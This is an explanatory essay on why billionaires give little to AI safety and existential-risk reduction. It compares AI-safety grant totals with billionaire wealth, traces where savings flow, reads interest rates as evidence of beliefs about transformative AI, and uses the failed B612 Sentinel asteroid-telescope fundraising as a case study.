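# Why large private fortunes are not directed toward existential-risk reduction and AGI safety

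## The question and the sums involved

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and large asteroids are the familiar candidates. Many researchers add artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety is the research, policy and institution-building meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Governments, companies and private donors fund some of this work, but the donors' share looks tiny compared with the fortunes that could fund more. People who take these risks seriously have been asking why for almost two decades.

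An early version of the complaint appeared under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 October 2008. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit working on AI risk. He argued in the post that no law of physics forbids the worst outcomes, including extinction, and that even atheists tend to reason as if something did. He advised readers who would rather be happy than dwell on this to wear a seatbelt, sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it), and "write a check to an existential-risk-mitigation agency now and then".

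Probably on the same day, a reader whom another commenter addressed as Consequentialist asked why so few people were doing anything of the kind, and why everyone with "significant loose change" was not signing up for cryonics and "super-saturating the coffers of life-extensionists, extinction-risk-reducers, and AGI developers". The reader supposed that trillions were sitting on hard drives as ones and zeros.

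Commenters gave different answers over several years. In 2008, Aron suggested that the intelligent and wealthy would see a quest for eternal life as laughably selfish and a poor way to leave a respectable legacy. IL blamed conformity, the bystander effect, a preference for short-term problems and "the Silliness Factor". After the discussion moved to the website LessWrong in 2009, an anonymous reader argued that most people doubt that cryonics or life extension will work in their lifetimes. They also doubt that there are serious extinction risks anyone can feasibly reduce, the reader said, so it makes sense for them to spend the money on living better. AnthonyC, who mentioned elsewhere in the thread replying eight years late and so was probably writing in 2016, disputed the premise that the money is idle. AnthonyC argued that people with significant savings mostly hold stocks, bonds and other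 investments, and that banks lend out most of what is in accounts.

The 2008 question was about money for AGI developers and did not mention safety. The omission hardly mattered in that thread, because the developer Yudkowsky's readers had in mind was his own institute, which hoped to build an AI that was safe by design. Funding AGI developers no longer necessarily means funding safety, and investors have since funded AI development heavily. The research director of one wealth-data firm speaks of "hundreds of billions" going into AI. The part of the question that remains is why large fortunes don't go toward reducing extinction risk, including the risk from AI.

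### The fortunes and the field

A fortune is a stock, measured at one moment, while giving is a flow, measured per year. The same gift can therefore look small compared with the fortune and large compared with the income it earns. Someone worth $10 billion who gives away $200 million in a year has given 2% of the fortune, but 40% of the year's income if the fortune earns 5%.

*There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports the latest census by the wealth-data firm Altrata, which found that fewer than 3,800 billionaires hold a record $15.1 trillion. The 29 people with more than $50 billion each hold $4.1 trillion, or 27.2% of the total. In 2017 only ten people were that rich, and they held 7.2%. Maeen Shaban, Altrata's research director, considers AI the main cause of this rise. Among the 150 public companies in which billionaires hold the most wealth, Altrata found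 that those with a meaningful investment in AI since 2023 outgrew the rest by 23% in market value over 2024 and 2025. Shaban warned against treating that number as precise. Still, a good part of the wealth that might pay for AI safety now depends on the value of AI companies.

The figure leaves out fortunes below a billion dollars and everyone else's savings, so it understates the total wealth that the 2008 question covered. Much of the wealth it does count is in shares that the owners could not sell all at once at today's price, so they could not give away the full amount at short notice.

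For the flow, the best recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of grantmakers (people or organisations that choose which projects receive donated money) by a platform that is itself one of them. The version of 1 November 2026 has a table of thirteen funders. Its column for 2025 adds up to about $566 million and its column of expected giving for 2026 to about $1.85 billion. Set against the billionaires' $15.1 trillion, and against the $755 billion that this stock would earn in a year at an assumed return of 5%, the sums look like this:

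| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-safety philanthropy | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
| Share of the stock | about 1 dollar in 27,000 | about 1 dollar in 8,000 |
| Share of a 5% annual return | about 0.075% | about 0.25% |

The apparent tripling may be overstated. The 2026 total includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, but that sum covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The $250 million listed for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The $200 million listed for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The 2025 figure is probably somewhat low, because Manifund left that year blank for the Astralis Foundation,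 which raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

Double counting is a smaller problem. Some funders in the table pass on money from others. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. The 2026 total would fall by about $93 million, or 5%, without the money expected from BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons (a new pooled fund) and the $29 million that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, put into a round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even halving the total would only change the ratio from one dollar in 8,000 to one in 16,000.

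*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, quotes an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That estimate and Manifund's table do not count quite the same things, but no plausible difference in method could alone explain the increase from $50 million to more than a billion.

The 29 richest people hold about $141 billion each on average, and a 5% return on one such fortune is $7 billion a year, nearly four times what all thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. One person could therefore fund the whole field, so expense cannot be what keeps the very rich away. Altrata forecasts that the families of today's billionaires will inherit $6.6 trillion within ten years, an average of $660 billion a year, which is some 350 times the field's expected total for 2026.

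### What the philanthropic total leaves out

Manifund counts grants, but much AI-safety work is funded in other ways. The largest omission is probably what AI companies spend on making their own models safer, and the company figures needed to total that spending are not available. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In Gan's own model of an AI company, 5% of computing power goes to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements, but they show how easily company spending could far exceed donations. If 5% went to safety, one or more companies spending a combined $37 billion a year on computing would match the philanthropic total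 for 2026.

It is also hard to decide whether to count such spending. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can also make a model more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for that kind of safety work whatever its owners think about extinction.

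Companies also fund work outside their own organizations. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, or $50 million a year if spread evenly. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced a $5 million fund in September. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. It named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down. Manifund mentions all three but leaves them out of its table.

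Manifund's table also omits government funding. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research worth over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, so the money is partly corporate and philanthropic. In the United States, two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, a programme for university research on how to interpret and control AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. The table also leaves out the running costs of the public institutes that test AI models, which are separate from these research grants.

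Funders also invest in companies that sell safety or security products. Halcyon Futures, which helps start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more. It reports 30 organisations launched and $500 million in follow-on funding raised. The $500 million is cumulative and covers all three fields, so it cannot be included in a yearly total for AI safety. Coefficient Giving has also begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default it donates all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a health charity. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

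The count also misses smaller foundations and people who give directly to a research group. It rightly leaves out money that people have only promised, such as the shares that founders and employees of AI companies have pledged to charity, because promises in this field are not always kept. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety; the fund seems never to have given the money, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

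With all this added, the world's spending on AI safety might be several times Manifund's total, but nobody has the numbers to confirm it. The table is still the right place to start for the narrower question of how much private fortunes *donate*.

### Why a small ratio is not yet a gap

The ratio of one dollar in 8,000 does not by itself show that AI safety is underfunded, because nearly any single cause looks negligible against $15.1 trillion. If AI-safety philanthropy grew to $10 billion a year, more than five times the figure expected for 2026, it would still come to about one dollar in 1,500. The ratio would look just as small even if the field had more money than it could use.

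A funding gap is the difference between what is spent on reducing a risk and what should be spent according to a stated standard. Without such a standard, showing that one sum is much smaller than another does not establish a gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on the standard chosen.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, named after a slang term for the probability that AI brings catastrophe, gives about the most demanding estimate of how much society should spend on AI safety. The paper models a benevolent planner choosing for everyone between two futures. In one, society accepts the risks of transformative AI. In the other, AI is certain to bring abundance, but society gives up a fixed fraction of its consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. The paper calculates the largest fraction the planner would give up before preferring the risky future. Even at the probabilities of doom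 given by Yann LeCun, an AI scientist whose estimates are the lowest among experts, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption each year. The planner would accept a one-time extinction risk at the moment AI takes over only if it were below 0.28%. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

In this model, the planner spends 10% of consumption and the danger is eliminated. No one knows how to achieve that at any price, and a sum worth paying for complete safety may be far more than anyone can usefully spend on research that lowers the risk a little. American households consume roughly two-thirds of what Gioino gives as a $32.5 trillion economy, so a tenth of their consumption is more than $2 trillion a year. A 5% return on the wealth of every billionaire on earth would cover about a third of that. The gap is vast by this standard, but it is a gap in what whole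 societies spend, and philanthropy could not close it.

The amount needed depends on the standard used. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is a demand on companies and would give donors no particular role. A grantmaker would more likely ask about absorptive capacity, meaning how much money a field can spend well in a given period with the people, projects and grantmakers it has. By this standard, the sums can be very small. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, ran an open round with $1 million to give away. It received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Another 58 grants of the same average size would have cost less than $2 million.

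One small round says little about the needs of large research organisations, and a field can grow its capacity if donors pay for that first. Still, less than $2 million and more than $2 trillion are a millionfold apart, and both are honest answers to the question of how much is missing. Anyone who claims that the rich have left a gap owes an account of which standard they have in mind, and then a reason why the rich have not met it. Eight such reasons are worth testing against what particular donors did:

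- Savings are already at work elsewhere, in businesses, houses and government debt.
- A lower chance of extinction is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid, so each person can free ride by leaving the bill to others.
- Most wealthy people do not believe that the risk is serious, or that money can reduce it.
- Donors mean to give, but later.
- Some of the people best placed to pay profit from building AI, or want to build it themselves.
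- Donors want measurable results, and nobody can point to a catastrophe that did not happen.
- There are too few good projects, and too few people to choose among them.
- Scandals and broken promises have cost the field the trust of possible donors.

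## Where saved money goes

If AnthonyC was right that savings are not idle, directing a fortune toward AI safety means taking it away from something else. To check his claim, this section follows $100,000 held in three common ways: as a bank deposit, in an index fund, and as a founder's shares.

### A deposit, a fund and a founder's shares

AnthonyC says that if a surgeon leaves $100,000 of salary in a bank account, the bank lends most of it to somebody else. McLeay, Radia and Thomas, three Bank of England staff, call this a misconception in *Money creation in the modern economy*. Banks create deposits by lending, rather than waiting for savers' deposits and passing them on. The Bank of England's *How is money created?* gives the example of a bank that lends £100 by crediting the borrower's account with £100 of new money, which disappears as the borrower repays the loan. Banks created about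 80% of the money in Britain this way.

The loan comes before the deposit. A home buyer took out a mortgage, the bank put a new deposit in the buyer's account, the buyer paid the seller, and after other payments the money reached the surgeon as salary. Leaving it in the bank does not trigger a new loan. It does help the surgeon's bank a little, because when a customer pays someone at another bank, the customer's bank must send that bank some of its reserves, the money it holds at the central bank. A bank that lends too freely can run out of reserves. Regulators also limit lending by making banks hold capital against losses, and the central bank influences how much people borrow by setting interest rates.

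If the surgeon gives the $100,000 to a research institute, the surgeon's deposit shrinks and the institute's grows by the same amount. Nobody has to repay a mortgage early. When the institute pays a researcher, the deposit moves again. The trillions in savings do exist as ones and zeros on hard drives, and a gift moves them between accounts without using them up. The resource the gift uses is the researcher's time, which some other employer could have had.

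An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. If the surgeon puts $100,000 into one, the fund mostly buys existing shares from other investors, and the companies receive nothing from those sales. The sellers' money reaches a company only if they, or someone who receives it later, use it to buy newly issued shares or bonds. The surgeon's purchase still helps companies indirectly, because demand supports share prices, and a company with a high share price can raise more cash for each new share it sells.

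Shareholders also finance companies without buying anything, because a company that keeps its profits and spends them on new buildings is investing its shareholders' money. If the companies in the fund earn 4% a year on their market value and keep half, they invest $2,000 of the surgeon's money every year without seeking approval.

A founder can become rich on paper without receiving any cash. Suppose a founder owns a million shares that cost almost nothing, and an outside investor then pays the company $100,000 for 10,000 new ones. At $10 a share, the founder's holding is now valued at $10 million, though nobody has set aside $10 million to buy it. The only new cash is the investor's $100,000, which is in the company's account. If the next investor pays $20 a share, the founder gains another $10 million on paper but still receives no cash.

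The average billionaire holds most of their wealth in companies. According to the full version of Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026), stakes in listed companies make up 38.0% of their assets, stakes in private companies 34.5%, and property and luxuries such as art only 1.7%. The remaining 25.8% is liquid. This category includes dividends and easily sold investments as well as cash, and the census doesn't report cash separately, so cash is at most about a quarter of the total. Multimillionaires surveyed for Long Angle's *High-Net-Worth Asset Allocation* (2026) held 5% of their assets in cash and 51% in listed shares.

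Paper wealth doesn't explain why so little money goes to AI safety, though it does explain how Elon Musk could become the first trillionaire when SpaceX listed its shares in mid-2026 and then stop being one. Imberg and Shaban put the median billionaire's fortune at close to $2 billion. If a quarter of that is liquid, the typical billionaire could give away $10 million many times over without touching the company that made the fortune. Applying the same share to all billionaire wealth gives about $3.9 trillion in liquid assets, though this estimate is crude because the richest may hold a smaller share in liquid form.

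### Saving, investment and other people's debts

There is a stronger version of AnthonyC's point, which rests on an accounting identity. In an economy with no government and no foreign trade, people either consume what they produce or add it to the stock of buildings, machines and other capital. Saving is income minus consumption, so total saving must equal investment. With government and trade included, the identity becomes:

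private saving + government saving = net domestic investment + current account surplus

A government deficit counts as negative saving. The current account surplus is roughly the country's net lending to the rest of the world. The identity is true by definition, apart from statistical errors, and it seems to imply that anyone who saves is paying for new investment somewhere, such as a factory.

Saving equals investment only for the economy as a whole, not for each person. If a surgeon lends $100,000 to a neighbour who spends it on a wedding, the surgeon has saved $100,000 and the neighbour has saved minus $100,000, so together they have saved nothing and financed no investment. Whether the savings of the rich finance investment is therefore an empirical question, which *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) tries to answer for the United States.

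They first estimated how much the richest 1% save, using two methods. The first subtracts their consumption from their after-tax income. The second takes the yearly change in their wealth and subtracts the part that comes from rising asset prices, so the founder whose shares went from $10 to $20 is not counted as having saved $10 million. By either method, the top 1%'s annual saving, as a share of national income, was about 3 percentage points higher after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s.

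That extra saving had to go somewhere. These are the yearly averages from the second method, as a percentage of national income, with the other items in the identity:

| | 1963–82 | 1998–2007 | 2008–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving by the richest 1% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Saving by the next 9% | 6.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Saving by the other 90% | 4.6 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| Government saving | −3.0 | −2.6 | −8.6 |
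| Net domestic investment | 11.4 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Current account surplus | 0.3 | −5.0 | −3.3 |

The rich saved more, while the bottom 90% saved less, as did the government after 2008. The extra saving by the rich did not fund a rise in investment, which fell by more than half. It did not go to lending abroad either, since the country was borrowing increasing amounts from other countries.

Mian and colleagues then checked whether the rich were lending to these borrowers, using a procedure they call unveiling. It starts with American households' total debt, which in 2005 was almost exactly one year's national income. It first assigns each debt to its direct holder, usually a bank or an agency that bundles mortgages into bonds. It then divides each institution's share among those who hold claims on the institution. For example, if mutual funds own a tenth of a mortgage agency's bonds, the procedure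 assigns them a tenth of the agency's mortgages. It passes the funds' share to their owners, the banks' share to depositors and shareholders, and so on until the debts reach households, which it sorts by wealth. The researchers did the same for government debt.

American companies have built up large bank deposits and money market holdings since the mid-1990s. Those deposits are claims on banks that hold mortgages, so someone who owns only company shares can be financing other people's houses.

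From 1983 to 2016, the richest 1% added financial assets worth 4.4% of national income each year. More than half of these, worth 2.4% of national income, were claims on household and government debt, up from 0.6% a year before 1983. Between 1982 and 2007, the net household debt of the bottom 90% rose by 39 percentage points relative to national income, and the top 1% financed about 30% of the increase.

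These results rest on the proportional rule, an assumption that would mislead if, for example, rich people's mutual funds held fewer mortgages than other people's. The data stop in 2016 and cover a group far larger than billionaires. The accounting also can't show whether saving or borrowing rose first. The paper leans toward the view that the savings of the rich made credit more plentiful, but the totals would be the same if households and governments had wanted to borrow more.

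Still, AnthonyC's defence of savings is weaker than it first appeared. The money is being used, but much of it finances other people's houses, their consumption and the federal deficit. A rich person who says that their wealth is already building the economy may be right about their own company, but on average less than half of the financial assets that the top 1% added after 1983 went toward that.

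### How savers came to fund AI

The period since 2016 looks different in one respect, because companies are now investing heavily in AI. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and debt from earlier years bring the hyperscalers' potential exposure to slightly more than $4 trillion, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports.

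Buying a company's new bonds gives it cash, unlike an index fund's purchase of existing shares. Many of the buyers are pension funds, insurers and bond funds, which invest on behalf of people who may never have thought about data centres. The bonds alone come to about 165 times what AI-safety philanthropists expect to give this year. Not all of the money is for AGI, since data centres also run email and online shops, but one of the borrowers, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind, whose stated aim is to build AGI.

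Index funds add to this without any decision by the saver, because a fund that weights companies by market value holds more of whatever has gone up. If AI companies and other companies each make up half of a fund, and the AI companies then grow 23% more (the gap Altrata found), AI companies end up as about 55% of the fund. A person who thinks AI may cause extinction can easily have a pension that owns part of an AGI developer, lends to it, and lets it reinvest its profits. Selling the shares would barely help, because another investor would buy them.

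The 2008 commenter wanted savers to fund AGI developers. Savers have now done this, on a scale nobody in that thread suggested, by leaving their money in default investments.

The US government still borrows more than the AI companies do. *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts the year's expected US budget deficit at $1.9 trillion, about six times the hyperscalers' bonds. Savings are still flowing into public debt, the pattern that Mian and colleagues found.

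### The cost of moving money to a cause

A donor who gives away $100,000 also gives up what the money would have earned. At the start of December 2026, that was more than usual. Ten-year US government bonds that protect the holder from inflation were yielding 2.95% a year above inflation (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). At that rate, $100,000 grows in ten years to about $134,000 in 2026 dollars, at almost no risk.

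If a founder donates shares and the charity sells them, the company carries on as before, and the cash comes from an investor who would otherwise have bought something else. The rest of the economy again loses the use of the people and equipment that the charity hires. In AI safety, the work given up may be AI development itself, since the companies that build AI compete for the same machine-learning researchers.

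The tax on donated shares depends on whether the donor sells them first. A founder who sells $100,000 of shares after paying almost nothing for them owes tax on nearly the whole amount. At 24%, roughly the top US federal rate for shares held over a year, $76,000 would be left to donate. American donors can avoid this tax by giving the shares directly to a charity, which can sell them without paying it.

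Large sales also push the share price down, and the larger the sale, the further the price falls. A founder might own 10% of a listed company in which 0.5% of all shares trade on a normal day. If the founder keeps to a tenth of daily trading to avoid disturbing the price, selling the whole stake takes 200 trading days, or more than nine months. Other investors may also conclude that the founder has lost faith in the company. Selling a hundredth of the stake at the same rate takes two days and would probably attract little notice.

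The loss of control similarly depends on the size of the gift. A founder with 10% of the votes who gives away a hundredth of the stake still has 9.9%. Giving away the whole stake means losing any vote on how the company is run, which may matter more to the founder than the money. Shares in private companies are harder to sell because there may be no buyer, and even after a listing, a lock-up can prevent sales for some months, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

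These are all good reasons not to give away a fortune quickly, but they only weakly support giving nothing. If every billionaire gave 1% of their wealth in a year, the total would be $151 billion, more than 80 times what the AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026. Few of the donors would have to give up control of anything.

### Interest rates as evidence of what savers believe

Perhaps savers keep their money where it is because they do not expect AI to change much. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to check this. It considers AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and AI that kills everyone. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, and even less if they expect to be dead. If either belief were common enough, people would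 save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

In the simplest textbook version, which ignores uncertainty about growth, the real interest rate is roughly

r ≈ ρ + p + γg

Here ρ is plain impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. Growth of 30% with no extinction risk raises it to about 31%.

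Chow and colleagues backed the growth half of the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. They found that higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. They preferred bonds to shares because AI could push share prices either way: fast growth raises profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction makes shares worthless. A boom in AI shares is therefore weak evidence of whether investors expect a transformation. In their original post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

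One objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If AI produces goods that do not exist today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar could be worth a great deal even to rich people, so saving would make sense.

Another objection is that people who expect AI to take their jobs may want to save more, since capital would be their only source of income. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose model allows for differences between people. In that model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth jumps from 2% to 11%. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against being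 displaced by AI. In models like these, fear of AI is a reason to keep saving, and even to buy more shares in the companies causing that fear.

The extinction half of the argument has a more ordinary weakness. Someone who puts the risk at 3% a year still has a 74% chance of being alive and needing money in ten years, so few people would empty their pension over a risk of that size.

Attempts to infer investors' beliefs from market movements have given mixed results. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied US government bond yields around 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their model, this means a typical release made investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. They also showed that bond prices cannot distinguish "doom" from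 "bliss", a future so abundant that savings no longer matter, because a bond is useless to its owner in both. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields instead rose by about 0.10 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

The low rates that started the debate have gone. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest for more than a decade. In the United States, the 30-year real yield reached 3.02% on 20 August (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*), and the ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found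 that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

Today's yields are not clear evidence that savers expect AI to bring doom or bliss. If such beliefs accounted for one full percentage point of the yield, the simple formula would imply a 1% yearly chance of either outcome, or about 26% over 30 years. But rates also rise when borrowers want more money, and both AI companies and governments are borrowing heavily. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that data-centre investment pushes rates up but that weaker housing investment offsets this for now. Robin Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues from US saving and investment data that the budget deficit is the main cause. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields hardly moved,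 which Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes as further support. One week of trading is weak evidence, but the deficit explanation looks the better of the two.

Even 3% is far below what the formula gives for people who confidently expect explosive growth. If growth stayed at 2% for 20 years and then ran at 30% for ten, the 30-year rate would be around 12%. So for anyone who accepts the model, bond markets still give some evidence that savers as a whole do not expect such growth. They are much weaker evidence about billionaires. By Mian and colleagues' estimate, foreign investors financed slightly more of the extra US household and government debt after 1982 than the richest 1% of Americans did, and a few thousand worried billionaires could be too few to noticeably change the average. A saver who accepted the whole argument would have a reason to spend more,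 but could spend the money on a yacht instead of on safety research that mostly benefits other people.

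## The asteroid telescope that donors did not pay for

Asteroid defence, like AI safety, mostly benefits people other than the donor. It is a cleaner test of why donors stay away, because nobody disputes that asteroids hit the Earth, and in 2012 donors had a specific telescope to fund. That year the B612 Foundation, a Californian nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced Sentinel, an infrared space telescope that would look for asteroids on course to hit the planet. SpaceNews reported an estimated cost of $450 million. The foundation planned to raise this privately and compared the campaign to fundraising for a museum or a university building.

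B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year. It received about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, and spent nearly all of the 2013 money on expenses, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. At the 2013 rate, donors would have needed about 280 years to pay for the telescope, even if the foundation had no other expenses. In October 2015, its spokeswoman declined to tell SpaceNews how much it had raised for Sentinel.

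The danger was unusually visible during the campaign, when an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013. Even so, the foundation's revenue that year was only about $400,000 higher than in 2012.

NASA had promised technical advice and the use of its deep-space antennas, but no cash. Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt* valued this help at roughly $30 million. In return, according to *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*, B612 had to sign a contract with the builder, Ball Aerospace, by November 2012, pass design reviews in October 2013 and October 2014, and launch in December 2016. The foundation missed the first three deadlines, and NASA ended the agreement in August 2015. Lu vowed to continue the project, but Sentinel was never launched.

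NASA is now building its own asteroid-hunting infrared telescope, Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor. Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected* reported that the expected cost had risen from at most $600 million to $1.2 billion, and that the launch had slipped from 2026 to June 2028. The schedule has since improved. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) reported in May that the telescope was in integration and testing, with launch no earlier than September 2027. The launch alone will cost NASA about $100 million, more than 60 times what B612 received in 2013.

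Donors could reasonably have doubted that B612 could build Sentinel for $450 million, though disbelief in asteroids can't explain much of their reluctance. In 2013 B612 was paying only two employees and some consultants, and it had never built a spacecraft. NASA's later bill suggests that $450 million might not have been enough. Sentinel would also have done little to prevent extinction, so a donor who cared only about that had a fair reason to decline. By 2015 astronomers had already found about 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, whose impact would have global consequences, and none of those was on course to hit Earth any time soon. Sentinel's main target was asteroids wider than 140 metres, most of which could destroy a city but not civilisation.

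### What one donor gains

Protection from asteroids is a public good. B612 could not have protected only its donors, whereas a museum can charge for admission. Protecting one more person would also have cost B612 nothing. Anyone who expects others to pay for the telescope therefore has an incentive to free ride.

An example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that spending $1 billion would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 (an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured such an effect), and that the owner of a $10 billion fortune values their own life at the whole $10 billion. The owner would then have to spend $1 billion for a cut in risk worth $100,000 to them.

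The same cut in risk is worth far more to Americans as a group. When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life at about $10 million. This value of a statistical life is based on what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. For example, someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is valuing their life at $10 million. At that value, cutting the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 340 million Americans is worth $34 billion.

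| | Value placed on survival | Gain from the $1 billion | Smallest cut in risk worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | $10 billion | $100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| All Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | $34 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |

On self-interest alone, the gift would be worth its cost to the owner only if it cut their own risk of death by at least 10 percentage points. The country would break even if it cut each American's risk by 1 in 3.4 million. If the reduction fell between those two numbers, a selfish billionaire would refuse to pay even though the gift would leave Americans better off. A donor has a stronger selfish reason to fund life extension, since it might one day lengthen their own life.

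Most people are not completely selfish, and the owner in this example would need surprisingly little altruism to make the gift. For a 1-in-100,000 cut in the risk to be worth $1 billion to the owner, survival must be worth $100 trillion to them, or $12,500 for each of the world's roughly eight billion people. An owner who would pay $12,500 to save a stranger's life should therefore make the gift if they believe the estimate of what it does. Free riding explains why a purely selfish person gives nothing, but people who already give large sums to help strangers must be holding back mostly because they doubt the estimate.

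A telescope is also harder to fund in pieces than research, because it finds no asteroids until it is finished. A $10 million gift to Sentinel would have achieved nothing useful unless others gave the remaining $440 million, while $10 million for research pays for some researchers whatever other donors do. Even a generous donor might sensibly wait to see whether the campaign would succeed, and if everyone waits, it fails. Pledges that take effect only when the total reaches the target can help, although someone still has to pay for the early design work. A single donor could have avoided the problem by paying the full $450 million, which is 4.5% of a $10 billion fortune.

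Governments can stop free riding within a country by taxing everyone. In the example, the United States gains $34 billion from spending $1 billion, so it should pay even if no other country helps. But that gives other countries a reason to let the United States pay. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that NASA and the European Space Agency account for the vast majority of the world's spending on asteroid defence.

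Even the American effort is small by the usual standards. Chevalier puts US spending at less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024. She guesses that the work halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country or a substantial part of it, a cut of about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Assuming a generous total cost of $3 billion, the average cost per American life saved would be about $750,000, a tenth of her $7.5 million benchmark.

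The halving is a guess, and a low price per life may only mean that asteroid defence is a bargain. It's still odd that the government spent so little on it for so long. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first gave it hardly any money to do so. Voter opposition probably doesn't explain this, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may find it hard to judge how much to spend on such a small risk, and so puts little pressure on politicians to spend more.

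### Expecting the government to pay

Donors may also hold back because they think the government will pay, which economists call crowding out. In the simplest version, a donor cares only about the total the project receives. If the donor wants a telescope to have $40 million a year and NASA provides $30 million, the donor gives the other $10 million, or nothing if NASA provides it all. Donations should then fall when public funding rises, or when people start to expect it, and recover when the government withdraws its funding.

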